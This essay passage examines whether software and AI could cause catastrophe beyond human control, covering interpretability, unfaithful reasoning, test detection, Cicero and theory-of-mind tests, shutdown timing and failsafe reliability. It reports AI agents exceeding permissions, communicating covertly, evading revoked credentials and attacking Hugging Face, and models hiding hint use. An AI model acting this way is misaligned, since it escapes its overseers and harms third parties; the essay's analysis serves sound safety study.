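Engineers can inspect every number that training sets in a language model, but they can't state the purpose of a single number among billions the way a programmer usually can for a line of code. Nobody knows how to express a requirement such as "gives good medical advice" in mathematics, so there is also no formal specification to check the model against. Researchers have proved narrower properties of small networks, including experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks that had a few hundred artificial neurons each, but modern language models are far larger.

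Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing internally. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a plausible story, because the team changed a supposed cause and got the effect they expected. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only part of the computation. Explaining one short answer also falls far short of predicting what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

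Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check this text for signs of trouble. The text is far easier to read than the model's internal numbers, but it may not describe what led to the answer. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers slipped hints into test questions. When one of the company's own models changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal a bad plan that a model has written down, but a model could also have a plan that it leaves out. The method may also become less useful, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test would make these problems worse.

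Even so, within weeks METR could explain the Hugging Face attack better than anyone at Tyler could explain the first overdose. However, AISI's account of its own incident still has gaps.

### Will software stay within human understanding?

The second claim that Wood leaves to his critics is that all such systems will stay fully within human understanding. This was already false of software in general in 1986. One person wrote the Therac-25's program, which ran on a computer with a tiny memory, and its behavior still surprised the manufacturer. Today's language models are much less well understood, and companies are connecting them to more and more equipment.

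Wood questions the idea that people will keep up with software by merging with it, because their understanding might not speed up as fast as software that isn't limited by the size of a skull. He also asks why people with enhanced minds would avoid causing catastrophes themselves, since some of the world's most dangerous people are already more intelligent than average.

A more modest reply is that full understanding is unnecessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown what it did. Prediction without explanation is often good enough, provided that future cases resemble past ones and people can tolerate some failures while they learn. A catastrophe on the scale considered here meets neither requirement. The critic could also drop the word "all" and claim only that people will understand the small part of each system that guards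 the dangerous equipment. seL4 shows that this can be done for thousands of lines of code. But the claim then depends on how carefully companies build and use such guards, and AECL chose not to duplicate all the working interlocks from its previous machine on the next one.

Opacity alone does not make software dangerous. Most large programs are opaque to some extent, and most do little harm. A critic who doubts that software could cause a catastrophe may therefore be right even without showing that people fully understand the software.

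### How to measure opacity

*Prediction error on unseen cases* measures how well the people responsible for a system can foresee its behaviour. They write down what they expect it to do in situations that neither they nor its developers have tried, then run the system and count their wrong predictions. The count needs a baseline. If a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, someone who always predicts a refusal will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time without understanding the model. Testing whether people can predict which requests it will accept is more informative. Even a good score is weak evidence about very rare failures, for the reasons that Butler and Finelli gave.

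*Time to diagnose a fault* runs from the first harm until someone can explain the cause well enough to reproduce or prevent it. At Tyler this took about three weeks, and a second patient was fatally injured in that time. Within nine days of the 1987 accident at Yakima, AECL could tell its users how to avoid the problem. An organisation can measure its own diagnosis time before any accident by planting a harmless fault in a test copy of the system and timing its engineers. Retraining a model may stop its misbehaviour before anyone has found out why it occurred, and that shouldn't count as a diagnosis.

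The *share of code or behaviour verified* is the proportion that a proof covers, and it means little unless we know what the proof shows and what the rest of the system can do. A computer may run the seL4 kernel underneath millions of lines of unverified code. The proof shows that one program can't interfere with another's memory without permission, but not that a medical program will calculate the right dose. The share is most useful when it is measured against only the code that could cause serious harm if it were wrong. Engineers can reduce the amount of such code without proving anything. On the Therac-20, for example, an error in the data-entry routine could not cause serious harm, because a separate circuit controlled whether the beam could turn on.

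## Anticipating what people will do to stop it

Wood's fourth condition requires a system to anticipate what people might do, and to work out and carry out a response. Software can do this to very different degrees, which fall roughly into four grades:

1. *No anticipation.* The system behaves the same way whatever people do to stop it.
2. *Responses written in advance.* The authors foresaw certain countermeasures and programmed a reply to each.
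3. *Search.* The program works through an opponent's possible moves and chooses the action that does best against them.
4. *A model of particular people.* While it is running, the system uses what it observes about the people it is dealing with to predict what each of them will do.

A higher grade doesn't make a system more dangerous by itself.

### Bugs and prepared responses

An ordinary bug cannot anticipate what people will do to stop it. The overflowing counter in the Therac-25 skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass, whether or not engineers were looking for the fault. When AECL told hospitals how to avoid it, the program did not change to get around the advice. A bug can do harm for a long time only if people haven't found it or haven't acted.

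In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected when a car was being tested and only then turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's notice on the clues the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. The official test follows a fixed procedure, so a program can recognise it from a few of these readings.

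Volkswagen's emissions software contained no model of an inspector, but its developers knew what inspectors would do and programmed it to recognise a test, much as Stuxnet's makers prepared recordings of normal readings. This worked for years, on cars that included Audis from model year 2009. It failed when researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads, which the software was not equipped to handle. Some AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use at least some of the time, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

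Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how it was built to resist efforts to stop it. It disabled automatic updates and security programs, and it removed a backup that people could have used to restore an infected computer. Every infected machine also looked for instructions at a new list of 250 internet addresses each day, which made the instructions hard to block. Security companies, researchers and the registries that manage internet addresses formed a group, which became the Conficker Working Group, that worked out each day's list in advance and blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them.

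Microsoft announced the partnership on 12 February 2009. Eight days later it received reports of a new version of Conficker, which from 1 April would generate 50,000 addresses a day, spread across more than 100 registries. Some registries refused to block anything without a court order. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that nearly a million infected computers received the new version despite the blocking. The partnership still kept Conficker's creators from gaining control of the infected machines, which its members considered their biggest success. They considered the clean-up their biggest failure, and about seven million computers were still infected in October 2009.

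The program's authors adapted to the defenders by watching what the group was doing and writing a new version. The defenders therefore faced opponents who could anticipate them, but the program itself had only prepared responses, which were fixed once it was released. Researchers found the 1 April date in the code, so they knew how long they had to prepare.

### Searching through an opponent's moves

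A chess program can respond to moves that its programmers never considered. Suppose it has two moves to choose from. The first wins a queen if the opponent replies badly but loses a pawn if the opponent replies well. The second wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. The program assumes the opponent will make the best reply, so it plays the second move. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched up to 200 million positions a second in roughly this way.

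In poker, the program can't see the opponent's cards, and it must avoid revealing its own hand through its bets. Suppose there is £100 in the pot, and the program bets another £100 either with a winning hand or as a bluff. An opponent who calls risks £100 to win £200. If one-third of the program's bets are bluffs, calling wins £200 a third of the time and loses £100 two-thirds of the time, for an average gain of zero. Folding also gains nothing, so the opponent can't profit by guessing when the program is bluffing, even though the program knows nothing about the opponent.

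Programs can find such strategies by playing against themselves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, some self-play methods converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The professionals looked for weaknesses during the day, and each night the program calculated better responses to the bets they had made.

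### Cicero

A program that trains by playing against itself doesn't learn how to win when it needs human allies. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. Bakhtin and Brown had trained a program by self-play that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game. It did badly in games with several people because the way it had learned to play didn't match what human allies expected.

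Their next program, Cicero, which they built with colleagues at Meta, started with records of 125,261 games between people. About 40,000 of these included the players' messages, nearly 13 million in all. It predicted a player's moves from two things: what people usually do in that position after such a conversation, and what would benefit the player. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a move *a* is proportional to

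τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where τ(*a*) is the probability that a typical person would make the move, *Q*(*a*) is how much the move is worth to the player, and λ sets how much weight habit gets. For example, suppose that 80 per cent of people in some position would retreat and 20 per cent would attack, but attacking is worth 2λ more. The odds of an attack are then 0.2 × e² to 0.8, or about 65 per cent. With a much larger λ, the prediction would stay close to 20 per cent.

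Cicero chose the move that did best against the moves it predicted other players would make, wrote messages to fit its plan, and revised the plan whenever it sent or received a message. In one example, it was playing France and had offered England a truce. The board position was the same in each case, but Cicero's moves depended on England's reply. If England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85 per cent and withdrew its own fleet. If England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent and kept its armies on the coast. If England demanded that France also give up two other positions, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left the armies where they were.

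Cicero also had to allow for what each player didn't know. If it was planning an attack with an ally, the victim had not seen their messages and would move without knowing about the plan. Cicero therefore predicted each player's moves using only its own conversation with that player.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, without telling its 82 opponents that they were playing against an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent and its opponents' was 12.4 per cent (an equal share among seven players would be 14.3). It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. No opponent wrote anything during the games to suggest that they had noticed, though each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes, which left little time to dwell on Cicero's occasional mistakes. Cicero accounted only for a conversation's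 effect on the current turn, not for its effect on relationships with players later in the game.

None of these programs had general intelligence. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts, and Cicero's skill was limited to one board game. The researchers could also count Cicero's wins without knowing whether it was conscious. Wood's wording requires the system to calculate its own responses. Libratus and Cicero did so, and therefore meet the condition within their games. The Volkswagen software probably doesn't meet it, because its programmers did all the anticipating.

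### Outside a fixed game

Real defenders are harder to anticipate than opponents in a board game, partly because no list of legal moves limits them. Conficker's defenders, for example, got ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, to consider waiving contract terms so that registries could keep blocking names. A program that searched only the technical options on a network would have missed that move. A board game also has a position that everyone can see and a clear result, and a program can practise it millions of times with little at stake. There is no large archive of attempted shutdowns to learn from, and a system that mispredicts its operators may not get a second try.

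Success at poker or Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence that software could anticipate a power company's engineers. Routine defences are easier to anticipate, since an automated security tool may respond to the same event in the same way every time, and many organisations follow written emergency plans. Language models also start with knowledge that Cicero's designers had to build for one game, because their training text includes many descriptions of how people behave, in emergencies and otherwise. Experiments on theory of mind test whether the models can use that knowledge to work out what somebody believes.

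### False-belief tests

Wood leaves his critics to argue, among other things, that no such system will develop an accurate theory of mind, and so none will be able to anticipate countermeasures. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most work on the subject used *false-belief tasks*, which psychologists devised for children. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that she'll look in the basket. In another task, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what someone who reads the label will think is inside.

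The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models both kinds of task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training.

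*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) had already challenged an early version of that work, which used GPT-3.5. Ullman changed the stories so that the character would no longer have the false belief. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam, who finds the bag, believed it was full of chocolate. The figure was 98 per cent when Sam couldn't read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In one case, an accidental extra space between two sentences changed the model's answer.

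Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

People make similar mistakes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. Both did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tasks, and the GPT models did badly on altered ones like Ullman's. But 757 human participants also failed half of the alterations. If failing them proved the absence of a theory of mind, many people wouldn't have one either. The same study showed that a low score can be misleading. GPT-4 did worse than people at judging whether a character who had made a tactless remark knew the facts that made it hurtful, usually answering that it couldn't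 tell from the story. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every answer right, so its low score came from excessive caution about committing to an answer.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) also offers some evidence about what goes wrong. It changed the transparent-container story a little at a time and concluded that models often fail to make the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This failure involves understanding containers as much as understanding people.

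Newer models do considerably better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can reason at length before answering. They were nearly perfect on the classic tasks. On new stories based on Ullman's alterations, they also handled most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on, and Claude did better with its reasoning turned on than with it off. The models still failed almost completely on two alterations. In one, the containers were transparent. In the other, a flower stood on a chest instead of inside it, and someone moved it onto a suitcase while its owner was out. The owner would see the flower when he returned, but Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest.

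de Haan and colleagues think that the newer models find the right solution more reliably, but don't reason about minds in a fundamentally new way. Their tests included only two items for each alteration, and developers have released stronger models since. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a confident prediction that *all* software will fail to develop a theory of mind. Critics could point to plain failures in 2023, but by 2026 they had to rely on a few awkward cases.

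### From a story to a defender

Passing one of these tests is very different from predicting what someone trying to shut a system down will do. In a false-belief story, the test-taker gets all the relevant facts and has to identify one belief at one moment, usually from two possible answers. A system facing an operator would have to infer what she knows from a few clues, such as which files she has opened, and she could be misleading it on purpose. She could also respond in many ways. She probably has colleagues, and the group may decide differently than any one of them would. Even a correct prediction is useless to a system that can't act on it. The agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer in AISI's July tests evidently took account of his role, but he still refused its code.

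The flower story shows how a failure on the test could matter in practice. If a system didn't account for how looking at the monitor changed an operator's beliefs, it could easily fail to predict what she did next. But a system can predict people well without reasoning about their beliefs. If an office is empty every weekend, a program could learn from past records that nobody responds to alarms on Sundays. That prediction would be right until the staff changed their rota.

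The critic's claim has two weaknesses. Recent results make its prediction about all future software harder to defend, and its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. Volkswagen's software defeated the official test without any theory of mind, and a poker program can make an opponent's guesses useless without one. A system that did enough harmful things at once might not need to anticipate anyone. A more defensible claim is that no current system can reliably outguess skilled defenders who are free to change their methods. People can test that claim because it is about performance.

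### How to measure anticipation

A useful measure of anticipation is how much it helps a system against defenders who adapt. Testers could run the system with and without anticipation on an isolated network, giving both versions the same harmless task, tools, speed and permissions, and ask skilled people to stop them. The defenders could study the records after each run and change their approach. If *p*₁ is the share of runs in which the full system finishes its task before the defenders stop it, and *p*₀ is the share for the version without anticipation, the advantage from anticipation is *p*₁ − *p*₀.

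Suppose the full system finishes in 30 of 100 runs and the other version in 10 of 100. The advantage is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. This comparison doesn't require judging whether the system understands the defenders. It also separates anticipation from other strengths, since a system that succeeds only because it is fast will do about equally well in both versions.

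Removing only the anticipation is difficult. In a chess program, testers can stop the search before it considers the opponent's replies. In Cicero, they could replace the predictions about each player with predictions about an average player. A language model has no separate part for anticipation that testers could remove. They could give one copy no information about what the defenders are doing, but it could still anticipate their actions from how people usually behave, so the comparison would understate how much anticipation contributes.

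The result also depends on the defender. Volkswagen's software had the largest possible advantage against an inspector using the official test, because the cars passed with it and would have failed without it. It had no advantage against someone measuring exhaust on the road, since the cars failed there either way. A low score against defenders who adapt is reassuring only if the people who will be responsible for stopping the system also adapt, and the inspectors of Volkswagen's cars did not for years.

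## Speed relative to shutdown

A system can meet Wood's fifth condition, acting too quickly or too stealthily for people to stop it in time, without being fast. Malware that corrupted a country's medical records a few at a time might take years to do serious harm, and it would still meet the condition if nobody noticed until too late. Shutdown fails when

detection time + decision time + action time + effect time > time to catastrophe

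The left side is the response time. *Detection* runs from the first harmful action until someone who could respond knows that something is wrong. *Decision* lasts until that person, or whoever has the authority, chooses what to do. *Action* is the time it takes to carry out that choice, and *effect* is the time from then until the harm stops growing.

The last part can be the longest. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, the company withdrew a faulty update in 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. The last part can also be infinite. If a system has caused the release of a pathogen, turning the system off, however quickly, does not stop the infections.

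### Process safety time

Engineers who protect chemical plants make the same comparison. The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electronics and software, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process industries such as chemicals and oil. Both define *process safety time*. In IEC 61511, this is the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does not act. IEC 61508 ends this period slightly earlier, at the deadline for completing the protective action.

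Suppose a reactor's cooling fails and its vessel will burst in 60 seconds unless the pressure is relieved. A sensor takes 5 seconds to register the rise in temperature, a controller takes 1 second to confirm it, a relief valve takes 10 seconds to open, and the pressure keeps climbing for another 12 seconds. The response takes 28 seconds, which is fast enough. Many engineers try to use no more than half of the 60 seconds, called the process safety time, in case a valve sticks or they have misjudged when the vessel will burst. An operator who had to hear an alarm, check the gauges and walk to a panel would probably need several minutes, so the reactor's designers would have to automate the response.

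The engineers can calculate the 60 seconds from the chemistry and the strength of the steel. Nobody can calculate a comparable time for software catastrophes in general, because it depends on what the system does and what it can access. But a rough estimate is possible when the harm grows by doubling.

### Harm that doubles

If harm starts at *N*₀ and doubles every *d* seconds, then after *t* seconds it has reached *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to some threshold *N* and solving for *t* gives the time available:

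*T* = *d* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀)

The length of the window depends far more on the doubling time, *d*, than on the other two numbers. Halving *d* halves the window, while raising the threshold a thousandfold adds only about ten doublings.

The Slammer worm of January 2003, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, is a good test because researchers measured its spread closely. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides, gives a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds for the early stage. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and thought the true number was higher. At the early rate, growing from one machine to 75,000 would take log₂(75,000), or about 16.2, doublings, which is about 140 seconds.

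The real worm took longer. It reached its full scanning rate, more than 55 million addresses a second, after about three minutes, and it infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. One reason is that a worm that picks addresses at random increasingly hits machines it has already infected. If we allow for that but keep the early growth rate, the worm would reach half of the vulnerable machines in about 140 seconds and 90 per cent in about 165.

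The rest of the delay came from congestion. Each copy sent packets as fast as its connection allowed, so new copies soon had to compete with old ones for bandwidth, and some networks failed under the load. The doubling formula leaves out both effects, so it gives close to the shortest possible window.

Defenders can use only part of the window, because they can't respond until there is something to notice. The table compares Slammer with Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled about every 37 minutes, assuming 75,000 vulnerable machines for each.

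| | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Time from one machine to 75,000 | About 140 seconds | About 10 hours |
| Time left once 1 per cent are infected | About 56 seconds | About 4 hours |

A good security team might do something useful in four hours, but 56 seconds is too short even to convene a meeting. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered a quick response. By then the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so blocking relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automated defences could respond to worms this fast. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the outbreak, and the administrators who prevented infection were those who had acted before it began.

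Slammer is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. It carried no destructive payload. The congestion it caused led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted cash machines and one city's emergency call centre, but the harm was far below the threshold used here. The time to catastrophe depends on how long it takes to harm people, which is usually much longer than a program takes to spread. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid took half an hour, but staff restored the power long before the blackout could have killed large numbers of people. Even if deaths doubled every week, they would take about 20 weeks to rise from one to a million.

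People would plausibly stop most software disasters during this slower stage, which is a good reason to doubt that a fast worm would be enough by itself to cause a global catastrophe. But this holds only if people can still repair the damage. If an attack wrecked large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, stopping the software quickly would not restore power.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

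Slammer spread faster than its defenders could respond, but shutdown can also fail when people who are able to turn the software off take too long to decide to do it. Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in the country's listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened on 1 August 2012.

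A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function, unused for years, that no longer registered when an order was complete. New orders triggered it, and it kept buying and selling. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left the company with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, on which it lost over $460 million.

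At 8.01 a.m., before the error had done any harm, an internal system began sending staff emails that identified it, 97 in all. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9.30, senior people could see large positions building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, which it would have exceeded in less than a second at that morning's average pace. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

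Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to shut the system down. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The staff left the system trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because those servers still had the old function and more orders now activated it.

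Once someone at Knight had seen the positions building up, cutting the connection would have stopped new trades almost immediately. Knight therefore spent nearly all of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and attempting a repair that backfired. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it grew evenly, a rule to disconnect before diagnosing the fault, applied after five minutes, would have kept the loss to around $50 million. An automatic limit on the account could have stopped the trading even sooner.

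### The Flash Crash and the trading halts

A system can respond in seconds if people have decided beforehand what it should do. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. One cause was a fund manager's program selling E-Minis, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official report on what happened next. By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, and there were far more sellers than buyers. Twenty-eight seconds after 2.45, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

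Stopping the harm can be much easier than stopping the software. Nobody at the exchange had to find out who was selling or why before trading was paused. The pause only gave buyers time to return. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program went on selling until 2.51.

The pause covered only one contract. In the market for individual shares, some buyers and sellers had withdrawn, and over the next 15 minutes a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Trading across the whole stock market would have halted only if the Dow Jones index had fallen by 10 per cent, and at its lowest it was down a little over 9 per cent.

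Regulators and exchanges then added more automatic halts. From June 2010, trading in certain large companies' shares paused for five minutes if a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began to replace this rule with "limit up, limit down", which blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. They also changed the market-wide rule so that a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. That rule halted the market four times in March 2020.

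The halts have also done harm. On 24 August 2015 they interrupted trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth while some of its shares weren't trading, and the halts probably made the disorder worse.

Stock markets are also unusually easy to pause. Nearly all trades in a share pass through systems that regulators oversee, a five-minute break does little harm, and exchanges can later cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did in 2010. An AI agent moving from one company's servers to another's does not pass through any comparable system that regulators oversee.

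### Stealth as a long detection time

Stealth enters the inequality as a long detection time, although Wood treats it as an alternative to speed. Moore and colleagues pointed out that Slammer's continued scanning revealed its presence. If it had stopped after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

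OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after misbehaving for weeks. The attack is better documented than most. Most of the dates below come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI. The June alert comes from *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), and the dates of the attack come from OpenAI's technical report.

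| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent discovers that it can leave files on a shared internal system, which agents later use as a message board |
| 26 May | Agents first gain indirect access to the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, whose on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4 July | After the agents cause an outage, OpenAI revokes credentials and deletes the messages |
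| 8 July | Agents find another way to communicate |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers the intrusion into its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and realises that its own agents were the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

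Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Willison, they went from a single foothold to controlling several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the attack about nine days after it began.

Detecting the agents' activity accounted for only part of the delay. OpenAI's monitoring picked it up on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and about a month before that an internal team had seen agents using the message board and going online without permission. Both times, people at OpenAI had the information but didn't stop the agents. The countermeasures of 4 July stopped some of the activity, but only for about four days. A system that is good at anticipating people can also lengthen the time they need to stop it, by quickly getting around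 their restrictions.

Hugging Face didn't need to know whose agents they were to contain the attack on its own servers, but safety filters on AI models made its investigation harder. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the security team tried to use leading models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the filters blocked the work, and the team had to switch to an open model on its own machines.

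Containing the attack at Hugging Face also did not stop OpenAI's agents themselves. On 19 July, three days after the public disclosure, they were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where Axios reports they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Someone had to connect the two incidents before anyone could shut down the system responsible for both.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, so this long delay doesn't prove that they set out to hide from people. A system can go unnoticed because nobody is looking in the right place. Access to a Medicare portal went undetected for even longer. It happened in June 2026 and was discovered in August, and notice followed in September. At that pace, any window for shutdown shorter than several weeks would close before anyone detected the problem. Gradual loss of control is even harder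 to detect, because there may be no single event to find.

### How reliable a failsafe can be

Someone could dismiss Wood's concern by claiming that people will constrain all dangerous systems, perhaps with tamperproof failsafes that are "utterly reliable". Automatic failsafes could prevent delays like those at Knight and OpenAI. Safety engineers have tried to quantify how reliable such failsafes are.

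IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. The table gives figures for safety functions needed at most once a year, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve.

| Level | Average probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, and SIL 4 allows between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion. No level requires a failure probability of zero. The claim also covers *all* dangerous systems, and the more systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one failsafe will fail. If 10,000 plants each need their failsafe once a year, and each failsafe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one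 failure that year is about 63 per cent.

The engineers calculate these probabilities from the rate at which parts wear out or break. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault on average once in a million hours, and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. An emergency comes on average halfway between two tests, so the chance that the valve has already failed is about half of 8,760 divided by a million, or 0.4 per cent, which puts it in SIL 2. If either of two such valves can prevent an accident and they fail independently, the chance that both have failed is about 1 in 40,000. But if 5 per cent of faults disable both at once, for instance because the same technician adjusted both wrongly, the chance rises to about 1 in 4,000.

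The calculation works for faults that happen at random, as when hardware wears out, but software doesn't wear out. The Therac-25's counter caused the program to skip a safety check every 256th time, and testing the hardware would not have changed that. IEC 61508 calls such faults systematic and doesn't assign them a calculated probability. Instead, it sets stricter methods of design, review and testing for the higher levels, intended to leave fewer of these faults.

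These numbers mean even less when someone attacks the system. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 emergencies applies to a valve that fails at random, but an attacker who has found a way to disable the valve can do so just before causing the emergency, as Triton's makers attempted with safety controllers in Saudi Arabia. The chance of failure could then be close to 1, whatever the device's certified SIL. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires companies to assess such security risks, but the SIL still doesn't measure resistance to attack.

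The best counterargument is that a failsafe can be put where software can't reach it. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, whatever the software does. The Therac-20's independent circuits protected patients from the same data-entry error that killed people on its successor, the Therac-25. A critic can therefore reasonably argue that good engineering makes a disaster very unlikely for a reactor or a radiation machine. This argument depends on every owner of dangerous equipment paying for the protection and maintaining it. It is also much weaker for an AI agent that has copied itself to other people's computers, because there is no equivalent of the relief valve.

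### When switching off costs too much

A reliable off switch is no use if nobody is willing to press it. Slammer was easy to block because it used a network port that few essential services needed. Moore and colleagues noted that if it had used the same port as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. In May 2021, criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplied almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and within days many petrol stations had run out of fuel.

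Whether to shut down depends on the cost of doing so, the damage expected otherwise, and the chance that the threat is real. Suppose that disconnecting a regional power grid from its control software costs £50 million, and that ignoring a real attack costs £10 billion. Disconnecting is worthwhile on average if the chance of a real attack is above 0.5 per cent. If there are 500 false alarms for every real one, the chance is only 0.2 per cent, and a sensible manager leaves the software running every time, including during the real attack.

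The manager could wait for better evidence, but when harm keeps doubling, most of the evidence arrives near the end of the window. Making shutdown cheaper may be better. If staff can run the grid by hand, as they did in Ukraine, disconnecting the software might cost only £5 million. The threshold would then fall to 0.05 per cent, and the manager should disconnect the software at every alarm. Companies that get rid of their manual controls therefore lose a way to recover after an attack and become slower to respond to the next one.

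Operators can fail to stop software even when stopping it would cause relatively little disruption. OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue, although stopping it would have been much less disruptive than disconnecting a grid. Axios quotes the company as admitting that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Options of last resort

If a system had already spread around the world, switching it off at its source wouldn't be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, and leaves aside local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

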